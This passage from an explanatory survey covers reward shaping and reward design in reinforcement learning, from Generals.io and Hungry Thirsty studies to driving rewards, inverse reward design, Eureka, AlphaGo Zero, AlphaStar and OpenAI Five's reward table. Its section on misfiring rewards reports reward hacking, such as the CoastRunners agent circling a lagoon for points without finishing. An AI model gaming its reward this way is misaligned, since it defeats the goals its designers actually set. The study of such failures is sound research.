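| Event | Castles, agent to enemy | Flat bonus | Change in potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent takes a castle | 3 to 1 | +0.20 | +0.21 |
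| The enemy takes it back | 2 to 2 | 0 | −0.21 |
| The agent takes it again | 3 to 1 | +0.20 | +0.21 |
| The enemy takes it back | 2 to 2 | 0 | −0.21 |
| Total | | +0.40 | 0 |

With the flat bonus, the agent gains reward by losing the castle and retaking it. Self-play could make this worse because each capture rewards one player without penalizing the other, so two copies of the same agent could both earn more by passing a castle back and forth than by trying to win. If the designer also subtracts 0.2 for each lost castle, the bonus becomes a potential equal to 0.2 times the number of castles held. Subtracting the remaining potential at the end of the game, as usual, then keeps the bonus from changing which play is best.

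### How the shaped agent played

Straka and Schmid collected 347,000 recorded games and kept 16,320 that were fairly short, came from the latest version of the game, and included at least one highly rated player. The agent first spent three hours learning to predict the human players' moves, then improved through self-play against its three most recent predecessors. The best model trained this way for 36 hours on one graphics processor (GPU) and reached the top 25 on the public ranking.

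Straka and Schmid also compared versions of the agent with and without shaping. Without shaping, it soon learned to spend most of the game gathering an army and attacking, a plan that experienced players could defend against. With shaping, it built up a material advantage and took fewer unnecessary risks. The shaped version won 71.9% of 2,000 games against the unshaped one.

This figure is precise to about two percentage points, but only for these two agents, since the paper doesn't report repeated training runs. The gap was also smaller against the version that had only imitated people, which the unshaped agent beat in 68.8% of games and the shaped agent in 73.6%. Shaping seems to have helped mostly against the kind of aggressive play the unshaped agent had learned.

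### Why the same best play can lead to different learned play

The theorem is about optimal policies, and neither agent had found one. Training time is limited, so an agent may stop before it reaches the optimum, and a potential can affect which policy it has learned by then. An agent that gains points for land will take more land in its early games, so it gets more practice in positions where land matters.

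The timing of the reward has a large effect. Straka and Schmid's team trained their later agent with an algorithm that scores each move by the surprises that follow it, where a surprise is a reward plus the change in the network's prediction of the result. The algorithm multiplies a surprise $k$ moves later by $0.9^k$, so an event fifty moves later counts for about 0.005 of its full size. Games last hundreds of moves, and the network's predictions are uninformative at first, so a win initially has almost no effect on the scores of opening moves. Over many games, the network learns to predict wins from earlier and earlier positions, and these predictions eventually give useful feedback on the opening. A shaping reward gives feedback on a land capture immediately, long before the predictions become useful.

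Self-play can also keep an agent in a bad habit. If both copies attack all the time and neither defends well, attacking wins often enough that training does little to change the habit. This may be what happened to the unshaped agent, since strong human defenders could stop it. A potential that rewards land and castles encourages each copy to try something else, and attackers then face richer and better-defended opponents.

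### Superhuman play from wins and losses alone

A year later, the same research group stopped using the potential. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent whose only rewards were +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Games that reached 2,048 moves ended with 0 for both sides. The agent started from random play, used no human games, and trained only against its current self.

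The team entered it in the public ranking for two months. It was first in all ten weekly tables and won 946 of its 1,147 rated games. It won 189 games and lost 67 against the player the community considers the best ever. It beat another top player 32 to 18, a result with about a 3% probability if the two were equally strong. It also won 22 of 23 games against the shaped agent from 2025 and lost the other because of a connection failure.

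"Superhuman" is a fair description of these results, although the size of the lead depends on the rating method. The agent came first under all six methods the team tried, but under one of them there was still a 25% chance that some other player was at least as strong. Speed may also have helped a little, since the agent took about 0.03 seconds to choose a move, while a person has to keep up with two moves per second for the whole game.

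The result shows that an agent can reach this level in Generals.io without a potential, but not that the potential limited the earlier agent, because the two agents differed in many other ways.

| | 2025 agent | 2026 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | Three hours of imitating human games | Nothing |
| Reward | Win or loss, plus the potential | Win or loss |
| Network | Convolutional, a type designed for images | Transformer, the type used in language models |
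| Opponents in training | Its three latest predecessors | Its current self |
| Starting distance between generals | At least 15 steps | 2 to 6 steps at first, 17 to 28 at the end |
| Computing time for self-play | 36 hours on one GPU | Seven days on four newer GPUs |

### What shaping added in a controlled test

Straka and colleagues isolated the effect of reward shaping in an ablation, training four agents with shaping and four without. All eight runs used the same smaller network, the same smaller boards and one GPU each. The potential was simpler than the one used in 2025. Land and army each had a weight of 0.3, and castles had none. The army score stopped rising once an agent's army was 1.6 times the size of the enemy's, and the land score stopped rising at 1.3 times. The potential was zero at the end of every game, as the theorem requires.

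They measured strength in Elo, a rating scale on which a lead of 150 points predicts winning about 70% of games and a lead of 90 about 63%. The shaped agents were slightly behind on average for roughly the first seven hours, then pulled ahead. After 24 hours, they led by about 150 points and won 75% of direct games. After 48 hours, their lead had shrunk to about 90 points, and they won 65% of direct games.

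The shaped agents' lead after 48 hours varied widely. The team matched each shaped run with an unshaped run that started from the same random numbers. In two pairs, the shaped agent led by 152 and 219 points, and in the other two the agents were level. With only four pairs, a 95% confidence interval for the average lead runs from about −80 to 270 points. The early benefit of shaping is fairly convincing, since all four shaped agents were ahead of their partners for many hours, but whether any of it remains after two days is much less certain.

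Straka and colleagues suspect that the lead would keep shrinking with more training. That fits Wiewiora's view that a potential acts as a first guess and matters less as experience accumulates. But the full-size agent trained on roughly fifteen times as many game turns as the longest ablation runs, and the team didn't train a shaped agent at that scale. A full-size shaped agent might have been stronger still.

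The ablation also provides little evidence about the strategic judgement in the 2025 potential. It left out castles, so it didn't test whether they deserve the largest weight. The agents played only one another, so the test can't show whether those trained without shaping had the over-aggressive style that human players could exploit.

### More games instead of more advice

The later team could do without shaping partly because it could play far more games. Its new simulator ran 684,000 game turns per second, about 78 times as many as the old one's 8,800 on the same processors. On one GPU, it ran 42.8 million per second.

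That last figure exaggerates the gain for training, because it comes from games with random moves. An agent in training also has to run its network for every move and learn from the results. The final run played about 40 billion turns in seven days, or under 70,000 per second across its four GPUs. Still, the old simulator would have needed more than seven weeks at its top speed to play those games, even without any learning.

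The new network probably helped too. Straka and Schmid reported that their 2025 agent sometimes got stuck in dead ends between mountains, which they blamed on the convolutional network's inability to work out distances. The 2026 network also receives better information from memory, including the size of each enemy army when the agent last saw it and how long ago that was. Straka and colleagues didn't test the network separately, so it's unknown how much of the improvement came from it.

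They did test two general changes to the training method. The first was to learn only from the moves whose results differed most from the network's predictions. In a separate test with 24-hour runs, this raised ratings by 150 to 250 points, roughly as much as the potential did in the same time. The second was to play with an average of the network's recent versions instead of the latest one, which added 65 points on average from the 4,000th round of training onwards. Neither requires any knowledge of Generals.io. (The ratings come from different tournaments, so only a rough comparison is possible.)

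For a designer with one GPU and one day, the potential is an easy improvement, since it takes a few lines of code and doesn't change the best policy. With 672 hours of GPU time, as in the final run, it may not be worth including.

### Starting close to the enemy

The agent still needed some human help with the sparse reward. Straka and colleagues report that training directly on the full game wasn't effective, because the two generals are at least 17 steps apart and a player who moves at random rarely captures the enemy general.

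The agent trained on a curriculum instead. At first, the generals were 2 to 6 steps apart, so even random play often ended in a capture. The distance then grew in four stages, to 4–8, 6–13, 11–17 and 17–28 steps. The agent advanced a stage whenever it won at least 60% of 512 test games against a random opponent. This is a low standard, but an agent that meets it captures generals often enough to learn from the results.

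The curriculum contains much less strategy than the potential. Its designer had to know that capturing the general wins the game and that a nearby general is easier to capture, but not how many soldiers a castle is worth. The curriculum also does not change the reward. The early stages might teach the agent to rush at the enemy, since a quick attack is likely to work when the generals are four steps apart. But the last stage uses the distances of the real game, where an agent that rushes recklessly will lose to copies of itself that have learned to defend.

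The designers also chose what the agent observes, including the current point in the fifty-move cycle after which ordinary land produces new units. Experienced players time their attacks around this moment because land captured just before it soon produces units. The agent still had to discover that tactic by itself.

Both groups of agents in the reward ablation used the curriculum, so the experiment doesn't show whether shaping could have replaced it. It might have, because even random moves change how much land a player holds, and the potential would have turned those changes into feedback from the first game. A third group, trained with shaping but without the curriculum and starting every game at full distance, would test this.

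## Why do experts write rewards that misfire?

Potential-based shaping stops a designer's mistaken judgement from changing the best play, but many designers write their judgement into the reward without that protection. In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described an agent that had learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for finishing, and the team used the points as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there, catching fire and ramming other boats, and scored about 20% more on average than human players who raced properly.

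The points were a proxy, a measurable quantity that designers reward in place of the real goal. Designers use proxies because the real goal is often too complex to write down exactly, which *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes in its mathematical model. But reinforcement learning experts also write bad rewards for goals that can be stated in one line.

### Thirty specialists and a simple game

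Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, gave 30 people an hour to train an agent for a game called Hungry Thirsty. The agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It has 200 steps and should spend as few of them hungry as possible. Eating removes hunger for one step, but the agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty. After drinking, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step, so it has to keep walking between the food and the water.

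Participants chose a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They also chose the learning algorithm and its settings, and could retrain the agent and change their choices. Most were graduate students at US research universities. "Expert" is a loose term here, since some may have qualified only by passing a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth.

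A reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise describes the goal exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from it. All but one of the 30 participants still added hints, and 16 submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong in at least one layout of the grid. Twenty-five of the rewards led to the right policy when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners.

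### How sensible scores produce a bad plan

One participant thought aloud while choosing the reward values. The participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, the best state, and −1 for being both, the worst. Because the participant considered thirst worse than hunger, being only hungry earned 0.3 and being only thirsty earned −0.35. Each value seems reasonable, but the best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink until the game ends.

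A simplified version of the game shows why. Suppose the food is six steps from the water and thirst always returns after ten steps. A round trip then takes 17 steps:

| What the agent does | Its condition | Steps | Reward per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks to the food | Hungry | 6 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Eats | Neither | 4 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Walks back | Hungry and thirsty | 6 | −1 | −6.0 |
| Drinks | Hungry | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
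| Whole trip | | 17 | | 0.1 |

An agent that spends the same 17 steps at the water earns 17 × 0.3 = 5.1 and never eats.

The reward misfires because of the values the participant chose, not how they ranked the four conditions. If being only hungry earns −0.3 instead of 0.3, the ranking stays the same, but the round trip then totals −4.1 and staying at the water totals −5.1, so the agent does better by going to eat. The total depends on how long the agent spends in each condition, which a ranking doesn't include.

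The same arithmetic explains why a reward can work in one layout and fail in another. A second participant submitted a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of the two, and −0.05 for being both. When the food is three steps away, a round trip takes 14 steps and earns 8.85, compared with 7 for staying at the water. When it is nine steps away, the trip takes 20 steps and earns 5.55, compared with 10 for staying. Booth and colleagues found that this reward was valid when the food and water were in adjacent corners and invalid when they were in opposite ones. During the session, this participant had even said that rewarding an agent for being hungry but not thirsty was a mistake, because it could collect the reward at the water.

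Booth and colleagues think the invalid rewards came mainly from this habit of judging each moment by itself. Of the 30 participants, 83% reasoned this way at some point, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up or that the agent might spend longer in some conditions than others. The squad game's bonus for every turn spent beside the defender comes from the same habit.

### Tuning a reward to one algorithm

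Booth and colleagues also surveyed 24 people who had recently written a reward function. Of these, 22 had refined it by trial and error, training an agent, looking at the result and changing the reward. Thirteen had started from knowledge of how the agent should behave, and ten from a statement of what it should achieve (some did both). Only two had tested their reward by scoring example runs, as in the table above.

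Trial and error can produce a reward that suits one learning algorithm and fails with another. To measure this, researchers trained agents on the Hungry Thirsty task with 5,196 rewards, then repeated the training with one setting changed. They compared the two rankings of the rewards using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a tau of 0.07, and changing the learning rate gave 0.11. They also compared how a smaller set of 107 rewards ranked under four algorithms, and the tau for each pair of algorithms was between −0.08 and 0.25.

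These figures probably overstate the problem. Each score is an average of only ten training runs, and random variation makes two rankings look less alike than they are. A different discount factor can also change which policy is best. With a factor of 0.5, for example, a meal six steps away counts for less than 2% of its value.

The most extreme results were less extreme when the team repeated the experiments, as usually happens. With one reward, agents using the DDQN algorithm had originally spent about 232,000 steps without hunger during training, while agents using A2C had spent 107. In 30 new runs of each, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, so the choice of algorithm still made a very large difference.

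Booth and colleagues found the same problem among their participants. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest layout, 15 had abandoned a better one. With at least one of three standard algorithms, the abandoned reward gave at least four more steps without hunger per game than their final choice. A few people would meet this test by luck, because there were several discarded rewards and three algorithms to compare. But luck is a poor explanation for the gap in one case, where a participant replaced a reward that scored 138,092 under DDQN with one that scored 1,031.

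Booth and colleagues recommend writing two versions of the reward. One defines the task and never changes, and the other helps a particular algorithm learn. A designer can then tell whether a change improved the agent's play or just raised its score.

### What published driving rewards would accept

Similar errors appear in published research on self-driving cars, where the stakes would be much higher. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers and studied ten closely, often writing to the researchers for missing details. They propose eight checks. Failing any of the first four means the reward is flawed, while failing one of the others is only a warning.

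| Check | Question for the designer | Finding or example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward pay for a style of driving instead of a result? | 13 of 19 papers did this, for instance by penalising lane changes |
| Order of preference | Does it rank two drives as people would? | 7 of 9 rewards gave a drive that ended in a crash a higher total than staying parked |
| Tolerance of risk | At what crash rate does driving score the same as staying parked? | All 9 accepted more crashes than a drunk teenager would cause |
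| Loopholes | Does bad behaviour earn the agent more? | A racing car kept to the centre of the track, which wasn't the best line |
| Missing outcomes | Does the reward leave out something people care about? | A reward for progress alone ignores the passengers' comfort |
| Double counting | Do two parts measure the same outcome? | A collision penalty and a charge for repairs both count damage to the car |
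| Trial and error | Did the designers adjust the reward until the agent drove well? | All 8 teams that described their process had done this |
| Incomplete description | Does the paper specify the whole task? | Only 1 of 10 papers did |

The check on risk compares a successful drive, a drive that ends in a crash halfway, and a car that stays parked. If $G$ is the total reward for each, driving and parking are equally good when the share of successful drives, $p$, satisfies

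$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$

Suppose a reward pays 10 points per kilometre on a ten-kilometre trip and subtracts 20 for a crash. A car that crashes halfway earns 30 points and a parked car earns 0, so crashing scores higher than parking. If the penalty is 150, a crash halfway totals −100 and a successful trip totals 100. Driving then scores at least as well as parking, on average, if the car completes half its trips, which means one crash every 15 kilometres. For driving to match parking only when the car averages 100,000 kilometres between crashes, the penalty would have to be a million points. That seems absurd beside 10 points per kilometre, and a designer who scores events one at a time is unlikely to choose it.

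Under the strictest of the nine published rewards, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk driver aged 16 or 17 and still score at least as well as a car that doesn't drive. Knox and colleagues describe their figure for drunk teenagers as a rough estimate, and one of the nine papers was about a racing game, where road safety doesn't apply. Such a reward doesn't always produce a car that crashes, because the agent earns even more by completing the trip. The tolerance for crashes matters when the agent can't yet drive safely and has to choose between driving badly and not driving.

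Some designers may keep the crash penalty low on purpose, because an agent that loses a million points in its first crashes may learn never to move. Agents in the Hedgemony project became passive in a similar way under extra penalties. Knox and colleagues suggest giving the agent a good policy to start from, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. With either approach, the final reward can still include the full crash penalty.

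### When common sense is enough

Simple hints can still help a great deal. In *Leveraging human knowledge in tabular reinforcement learning*, Rosenfeld, Cohen and colleagues (2018) asked 48 computer science students and three experienced programmers to improve learning agents with their own knowledge of a task. The students had 45 minutes for each method. One group of 16 students worked on Pursuit, a game in which two predators chase a prey on a grid. Fifteen of them wrote shaping rewards that made their agents perform better than an unaided agent. Averaged over all of training, the shaped agents took 45 steps to catch the prey, compared with 144 for the unaided agent.

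Another 16 students worked on the video game Super Mario, and 11 of their shaping rewards made the agent worse. The students also tried grouping similar situations together and telling the agent which actions have similar effects. Of the 48 agents they built in total, 34 did worse than the unaided agent.

A single piece of advice covers more of Pursuit than of Mario. In Pursuit, most students rewarded the predators for moving towards the prey and discouraged every other move. This is close to rewarding changes in a potential based on distance, and there is little else to know about the game. In Mario, the equivalent advice is to move right, towards the princess, but an agent that only moves right runs into enemies and falls into gaps.

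Rosenfeld and colleagues mainly blame the time limit, since testing a Mario agent took up to half a minute and the students said they needed more time. Tacit knowledge may also have contributed, because a practised player jumps over gaps automatically and may not think to reward the agent for doing so.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

If designers make such mistakes, an agent could treat the reward they wrote as a clue to what they want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) develops this idea with the example of a robot that must reach a target. Its designer has seen only grass and dirt, so they reward the robot for hurrying and keeping off the grass, and leave out lava. A robot that takes this reward literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest way.

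Inverse reward design assumes that the designer probably chose a reward that produces good behaviour in the training environment. Let $\tilde{w}$ be the weights the designer wrote for each type of terrain, and $w$ a guess at the true weights. Let $\tilde{\phi}$ count how often the robot crosses each terrain in training when it follows $\tilde{w}$. Then

$P(\tilde{w} \mid w) \propto \exp(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde{\phi})$

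where $\beta$ expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from $\tilde{w}$ to the likely values of $w$.

Suppose a lava square might carry no penalty or a 10-point penalty. The training map has no lava, so the written reward would produce the same route there in either case and gives the robot no reason to prefer one guess over the other. If each step loses 1 point, a four-step path with one lava square loses 4 or 14 points, while an eight-step detour loses 8. The robot plans for the worst plausible case, so it takes the detour.

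The same reasoning can guard against reward hacking. In another test, two sensors gave matching readings for every square in training, but on the new map one sensor read some lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The cautious robot went to the target that both sensors identified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the racing boat, because points usually go with winning, but an agent can find a place where it scores points without winning.

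In all the tests, robots that used inverse reward design entered lava substantially less often than robots that optimized the reward as written. Both kinds did worse when they identified terrain with a classifier that had not been trained on lava. The tests used small grid worlds. The method has to solve a planning problem repeatedly, which is hard in a large game. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid unfamiliar good things, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest having the robot ask the designer when it is uncertain.

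Booth and colleagues see their results as support for inverse reward design, since many rewards worked in the easy layout and failed in the hard one. But the method assumes the reward works in training, and five of the 30 rewards failed even in the easiest layout. If a reward makes the agent stand at the water throughout training, inverse reward design will treat this as evidence that the designer wanted it to drink. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their simple model of the designer leaves out systematic errors, and the habit of judging single moments is one such error.

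### Learning the goal from what experts do

Instead of using a written reward, an agent can infer the goal from an expert's behaviour through inverse reinforcement learning. This could capture know-how that the expert can't put into words. But the agent has to decide which actions reflect the expert's goal and which reflect a mistake. An officer who always attacks the flank may value flanking for itself, or may value winning and wrongly believe that flanking always works.

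No amount of observation can settle this without further assumptions. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) repeats Armstrong and Mindermann's short proof that, for any reward, some way of planning would turn it into exactly the observed behaviour. The officer's record, for example, also fits someone who wants to lose but plans very badly for it.

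Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the agent already knows the person's goal in some tasks or that the person plans nearly optimally. They trained a neural network to imitate the person's planning and used it to infer the unknown goals. They tested this on small maps with twelve kinds of simulated person, including short-sighted and overconfident ones. Half of the twelve also chose their actions partly at random.

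| What the agent assumes about the person | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Plans perfectly | 67% |
| Plans well but acts with some randomness | 80% |
| Has unknown biases, but the goals of some tasks are known | 90% |
| Has unknown biases, but plans nearly optimally | 86% |

Learning the biases thus worked better than assuming there were none. One version of the agent, which had no known goals and didn't start by assuming near-optimal planning, earned only about 3%.

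Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning people's biases is small compared with the accuracy lost by replacing an exact planning method with a neural network. They tested only simulated people, and their results support this conclusion only for the six who didn't act at random. For those six, an exact method that ignored biases averaged 96%, and the network that learned from known goals averaged 87%. For the other six, the exact method fell to 48% and the network reached 92%. Real experts act somewhat inconsistently, which favours learning the biases, but their habits also vary between tasks, which undermines the assumption that they always plan in the same way.

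### Letting a language model write the reward

Language models can now do much of the trial and error. In 2023, Ma and colleagues released Eureka, the program that Park and colleagues tested on a four-legged robot. Eureka gives GPT-4 a description of the task and the simulator's code, and GPT-4 writes 16 candidate rewards. The program trains an agent with each one and picks the best using a separate measure of success, such as how far the robot ran. GPT-4 then receives a summary of how each part of that reward changed during training, and writes 16 more. After five such rounds per task, Eureka's rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks.

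This process would catch some of the errors in Hungry Thirsty. An agent that stays at the water never eats, so a program that selects rewards by the number of meals would discard a reward that taught the agent to stay there. But people still have to write the measure of success. If they used points as the measure in CoastRunners, the program would keep a reward that taught the boat to circle in the lagoon. Eureka also tests its rewards with a single learning algorithm, so it can tune them to that algorithm as people do, but faster.

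Later systems changed how the model searches and how the results are judged. R\* (Li et al., 2025) separates choosing what to reward from choosing how much weight to give each part. The Hungry Thirsty participants often got the weights wrong. R\* has the language model write several programs that compare pairs of runs, then adjusts the weights to fit the comparisons on which the programs agree.

Also in 2025, researchers at Sony AI applied the approach to the racing game Gran Turismo 7. A language model wrote rewards from a text description, a model that can interpret images compared the resulting drives, and people added feedback. The agents were competitive with GT Sophy, the company's earlier champion-level driver, which was trained on rewards written by people. Comparing whole drives avoids the mistake of scoring single moments, but the agent may learn whatever looks good to the judge.

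These models also draw on human know-how, because they learned from text and code that people wrote. That probably included published reward functions, some of which have the flaws that Knox and colleagues found. Ma and colleagues report that Eureka's rewards often had little in common with the human ones for the same task, especially on harder tasks, so GPT-4 wasn't just copying them. It could still have combined familiar ideas in new ways, and the simulator's code reflects human choices about what to measure.

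A researcher could use the squad game to test how much a model relies on this know-how. They would reverse the odds, so that frontal attacks usually succeed and flank attacks usually fail, without telling the model the odds. The model's first rewards would probably favour flank attacks, because military writing recommends them. If the program selects rewards by games won, later rounds should correct the mistake, provided that at least one candidate reward lets the agent discover the frontal attack.

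## Do agents do better without human know-how?

A designer can avoid giving an agent bad advice by giving it none. Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, recommends something close to this in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), which is still the usual starting point for arguments about building in human knowledge.

### Sutton's argument

Sutton makes four observations about seventy years of AI research:

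1. Again and again, researchers have put what they know about a task into their programs.
2. The programs always improve at first, which pleases the people who wrote them.
3. In the long run, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold it back.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which puts more computation into search and learning.

Search here means examining many possible moves and replies before choosing one. The argument also relies on computation getting exponentially cheaper. The price hardly changes during a single project, so adding expertise looks like the best way to improve an agent. A few years later, another team can afford far more computation, and a method that can use it performs better. Sutton argues that expertise gets in the way because it takes time away from general methods and makes programs more complicated and less able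 to use extra computation. He concludes that designers should build in only the means for agents to make discoveries themselves.

His evidence comes from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In 1997, for example, IBM's Deep Blue used massive search to beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. This dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess.

The second observation is too strong. In the experiment by Rosenfeld and colleagues, most of the shaping rewards that students wrote for Super Mario immediately made the agent worse. Deep Blue is also a mixed case. The writer and physicist Michael Nielsen calls it a triumph of expert chess knowledge as well as of search, because its designers used expert analysis of games its predecessors had lost.

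Sutton's four observations, even if all true, describe research fields over decades. A designer with one GPU and one day is working in the short term, where Sutton agrees that know-how helps.

### Where the human work goes

Six days later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that people had only moved to another part of the process. One of his examples is the convolutional network, which applies the same small filters to every part of an image. Its designers built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere, so the network doesn't have to learn to recognise it separately at each position. Another example is a network that mistook a stop sign with bits of tape on it for a 45 mph speed-limit sign. People know that stop signs are red. If researchers fix the mistake by collecting and labelling more images, Brooks says, they are still building in knowledge through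 the labels.

Brooks would judge a method by its total cost, including network design, training data, electricity and special chips. He also doubted that computation would keep getting cheaper fast enough, since some chip designers thought the time for a single chip's computing power to double was growing from one year to twenty. Training runs have grown enormously since then, but partly because companies spend far more on them, which also worried him.

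The psychologist Gary Marcus had made a similar case before Sutton's essay appeared. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, writes an agent's abilities as

$\text{cognition} = f(a, r, k, e)$

where $a$ stands for built-in algorithms, $r$ for built-in ways of representing the world, $k$ for built-in knowledge and $e$ for experience. A true blank slate would have no $r$ or $k$ and almost no $a$. Marcus points out that AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that its makers at DeepMind said had started from a blank slate, had a search procedure, convolutional layers, the rules of the game and the symmetries of the board built in. An earlier DeepMind system for Atari video games had much less. Marcus assumes that it couldn't have mastered Go and concludes that the extra structure explains part of AlphaGo Zero's success. This is plausible, but he has no test of the Atari system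 on Go to support it.

Much of the disagreement comes from using "knowledge" to mean different things. Sutton recommends search, so AlphaGo Zero's use of it doesn't contradict him. Search also isn't know-how about Go the way a good opening is. The symmetries fit his argument less well, because his essay lists them among the things designers should stop building in. But he also praises modern vision networks for using "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". He evidently accepts some built-in facts about a task, as long as designers don't tell the agent how to do it well.

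### AlphaGo Zero and the human games

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. DeepMind's original AlphaGo first learned to copy expert moves, then improved through self-play. One version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and used no human games. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain that they did without human knowledge because it may be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable.

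AlphaGo Zero's network looks at a position and produces a probability $p$ for each move and an estimate $v$ of the result. A tree search then runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, concentrating on the promising moves. Its preferences, $\pi$, are usually better than the network's first guesses. When the game ends with result $z$, training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce

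$(z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$

The first part makes the network better at predicting winners, the second makes its guesses more like the choices of the search, and the third discourages very large weights. A better network makes the next search stronger, so search can replace the human games used to train the original AlphaGo.

The team reported three comparisons with programs that had learned from people.

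| Opponent | Result for AlphaGo Zero | Other differences |
|---|---|---|
| A network of the same design that copied human games | Ahead within 24 hours | The copying network had no self-play |
| AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol | Won 100–0 after three days of training | Network design, search and inputs |
| AlphaGo Master, which started from human games and then used self-play | Won 89–11 after 40 days of training | Master also had hand-made inputs and judged positions partly by playing out fast games |

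None of these isolates the effect of the human games. The first compares self-play with imitation alone, so the human-trained network never had a chance to improve on the experts. It was stronger at the start and remained better at predicting what they would do.

Better engineering explains much of the 100–0 result. In a separate test on fixed data, a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging two networks into one added about 600 more. The final version of AlphaGo Zero was rated about 1,450 points above AlphaGo Lee. These gains can't just be added together, but they suggest that Brooks was right that some of the human effort had gone into designing the networks.

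The match with AlphaGo Master is the fairest comparison, although three things still differed. Silver and colleagues write that human data may limit performance. Master started from human games and still beat top professionals 60–0, which is evidence against a low limit. The results show that an agent can become superhuman at Go without human games, but it is much less certain that human games do lasting harm.

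AlphaGo Zero still used some human knowledge, which Silver and colleagues list. They gave it the rules, including a precise method of scoring unfinished positions, and structured its input to match the 19-by-19 board. They also used the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game. But they removed a restriction, found in all earlier programs, against filling one's own "eyes", the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive. AlphaGo Zero had to learn from its own games that filling them is usually a terrible move.

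AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several corner sequences that professionals use, and later played new ones more often. But it was slow to learn ladders, long zigzag captures that human beginners pick up early. The order in which people learn a game is therefore a poor guide to what an agent will learn easily.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended the method to chess and its Japanese relative, shogi. The new program, AlphaZero, received no knowledge of each game beyond its rules, and within 24 hours it beat a world-champion program in each. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) adds that a network trained on one of these games can't play another well.

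### Human openings in AlphaStar

Agents learn less from random play in StarCraft II, because a player has to gather resources, build a base and raise an army before a battle can decide the game. DeepMind therefore used human games throughout the training of AlphaStar, which it described in *Nature* in 2019.

AlphaStar's network first learned to copy human play from 971,000 recorded games, which was enough to beat most ranked players. It then trained against a league of other agents. For each game, the training program could pick a human recording and give the agent its build order, the sequence of a player's first buildings and units. The agent earned extra reward for staying close to this sequence, as measured by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one list into another. If the human builds a barracks, a refinery and a factory, and the agent skips the refinery, the distance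 is 1. The agent earned a second extra reward based on how closely the units, buildings and upgrades it made over the whole game matched the human's.

These rewards are not potential-based, so they can change which strategy is best. An agent might build a useless refinery just because the human did. DeepMind limited this risk by switching on each reward only a quarter of the time. It also used many recordings, so the agents practised a wide range of strategies instead of settling on the first one that worked.

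DeepMind tested how much human data helped its StarCraft agents in an ablation on one map, with both players using the same faction. Agents with no human data were by far the weakest. Agents that first copied people and then trained to win did much better, and those that were also given human build orders did better still. AlphaStar, the final agent, ranked above 99.8% of active human players after 44 days of training.

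This result strongly supports using human know-how, but the ablation runs were much shorter than the final one. DeepMind did not publish a full-length run without human games, so the ablation can't show whether an agent trained without them would have caught up given more computation. If Sutton's argument is right, it eventually would have.

### OpenAI Five's hand-written rewards

OpenAI trained agents called OpenAI Five to play Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's main building. The agents learned through self-play instead of copying human games, but team members who knew Dota 2 wrote the reward function near the start of the project.

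| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 |
| Change in the main building's health | 5 for the full amount |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5, depending on the tower |
| Destroying a shrine | 2.25 |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 |
| Destroying all the enemy's barracks | 4 |
| Taking the Aegis, an item that revives its owner | 5 |
| Gaining experience | 0.002 per point |
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per coin |
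| Spending gold without using the courier that delivers items | 0.0006 per coin |
| Change in a hero's health | 2 for the full amount |
| Change in a hero's mana, the energy for spells | 0.75 for the full amount |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 |
| Striking the final blow on an enemy soldier | −0.16 |
| Killing one's own soldier to deny the enemy the profit | 0.15 |
| Dying | −1 |
| Losing the courier | −2 |
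| Being in the wrong part of the map early on | −0.15 per second |

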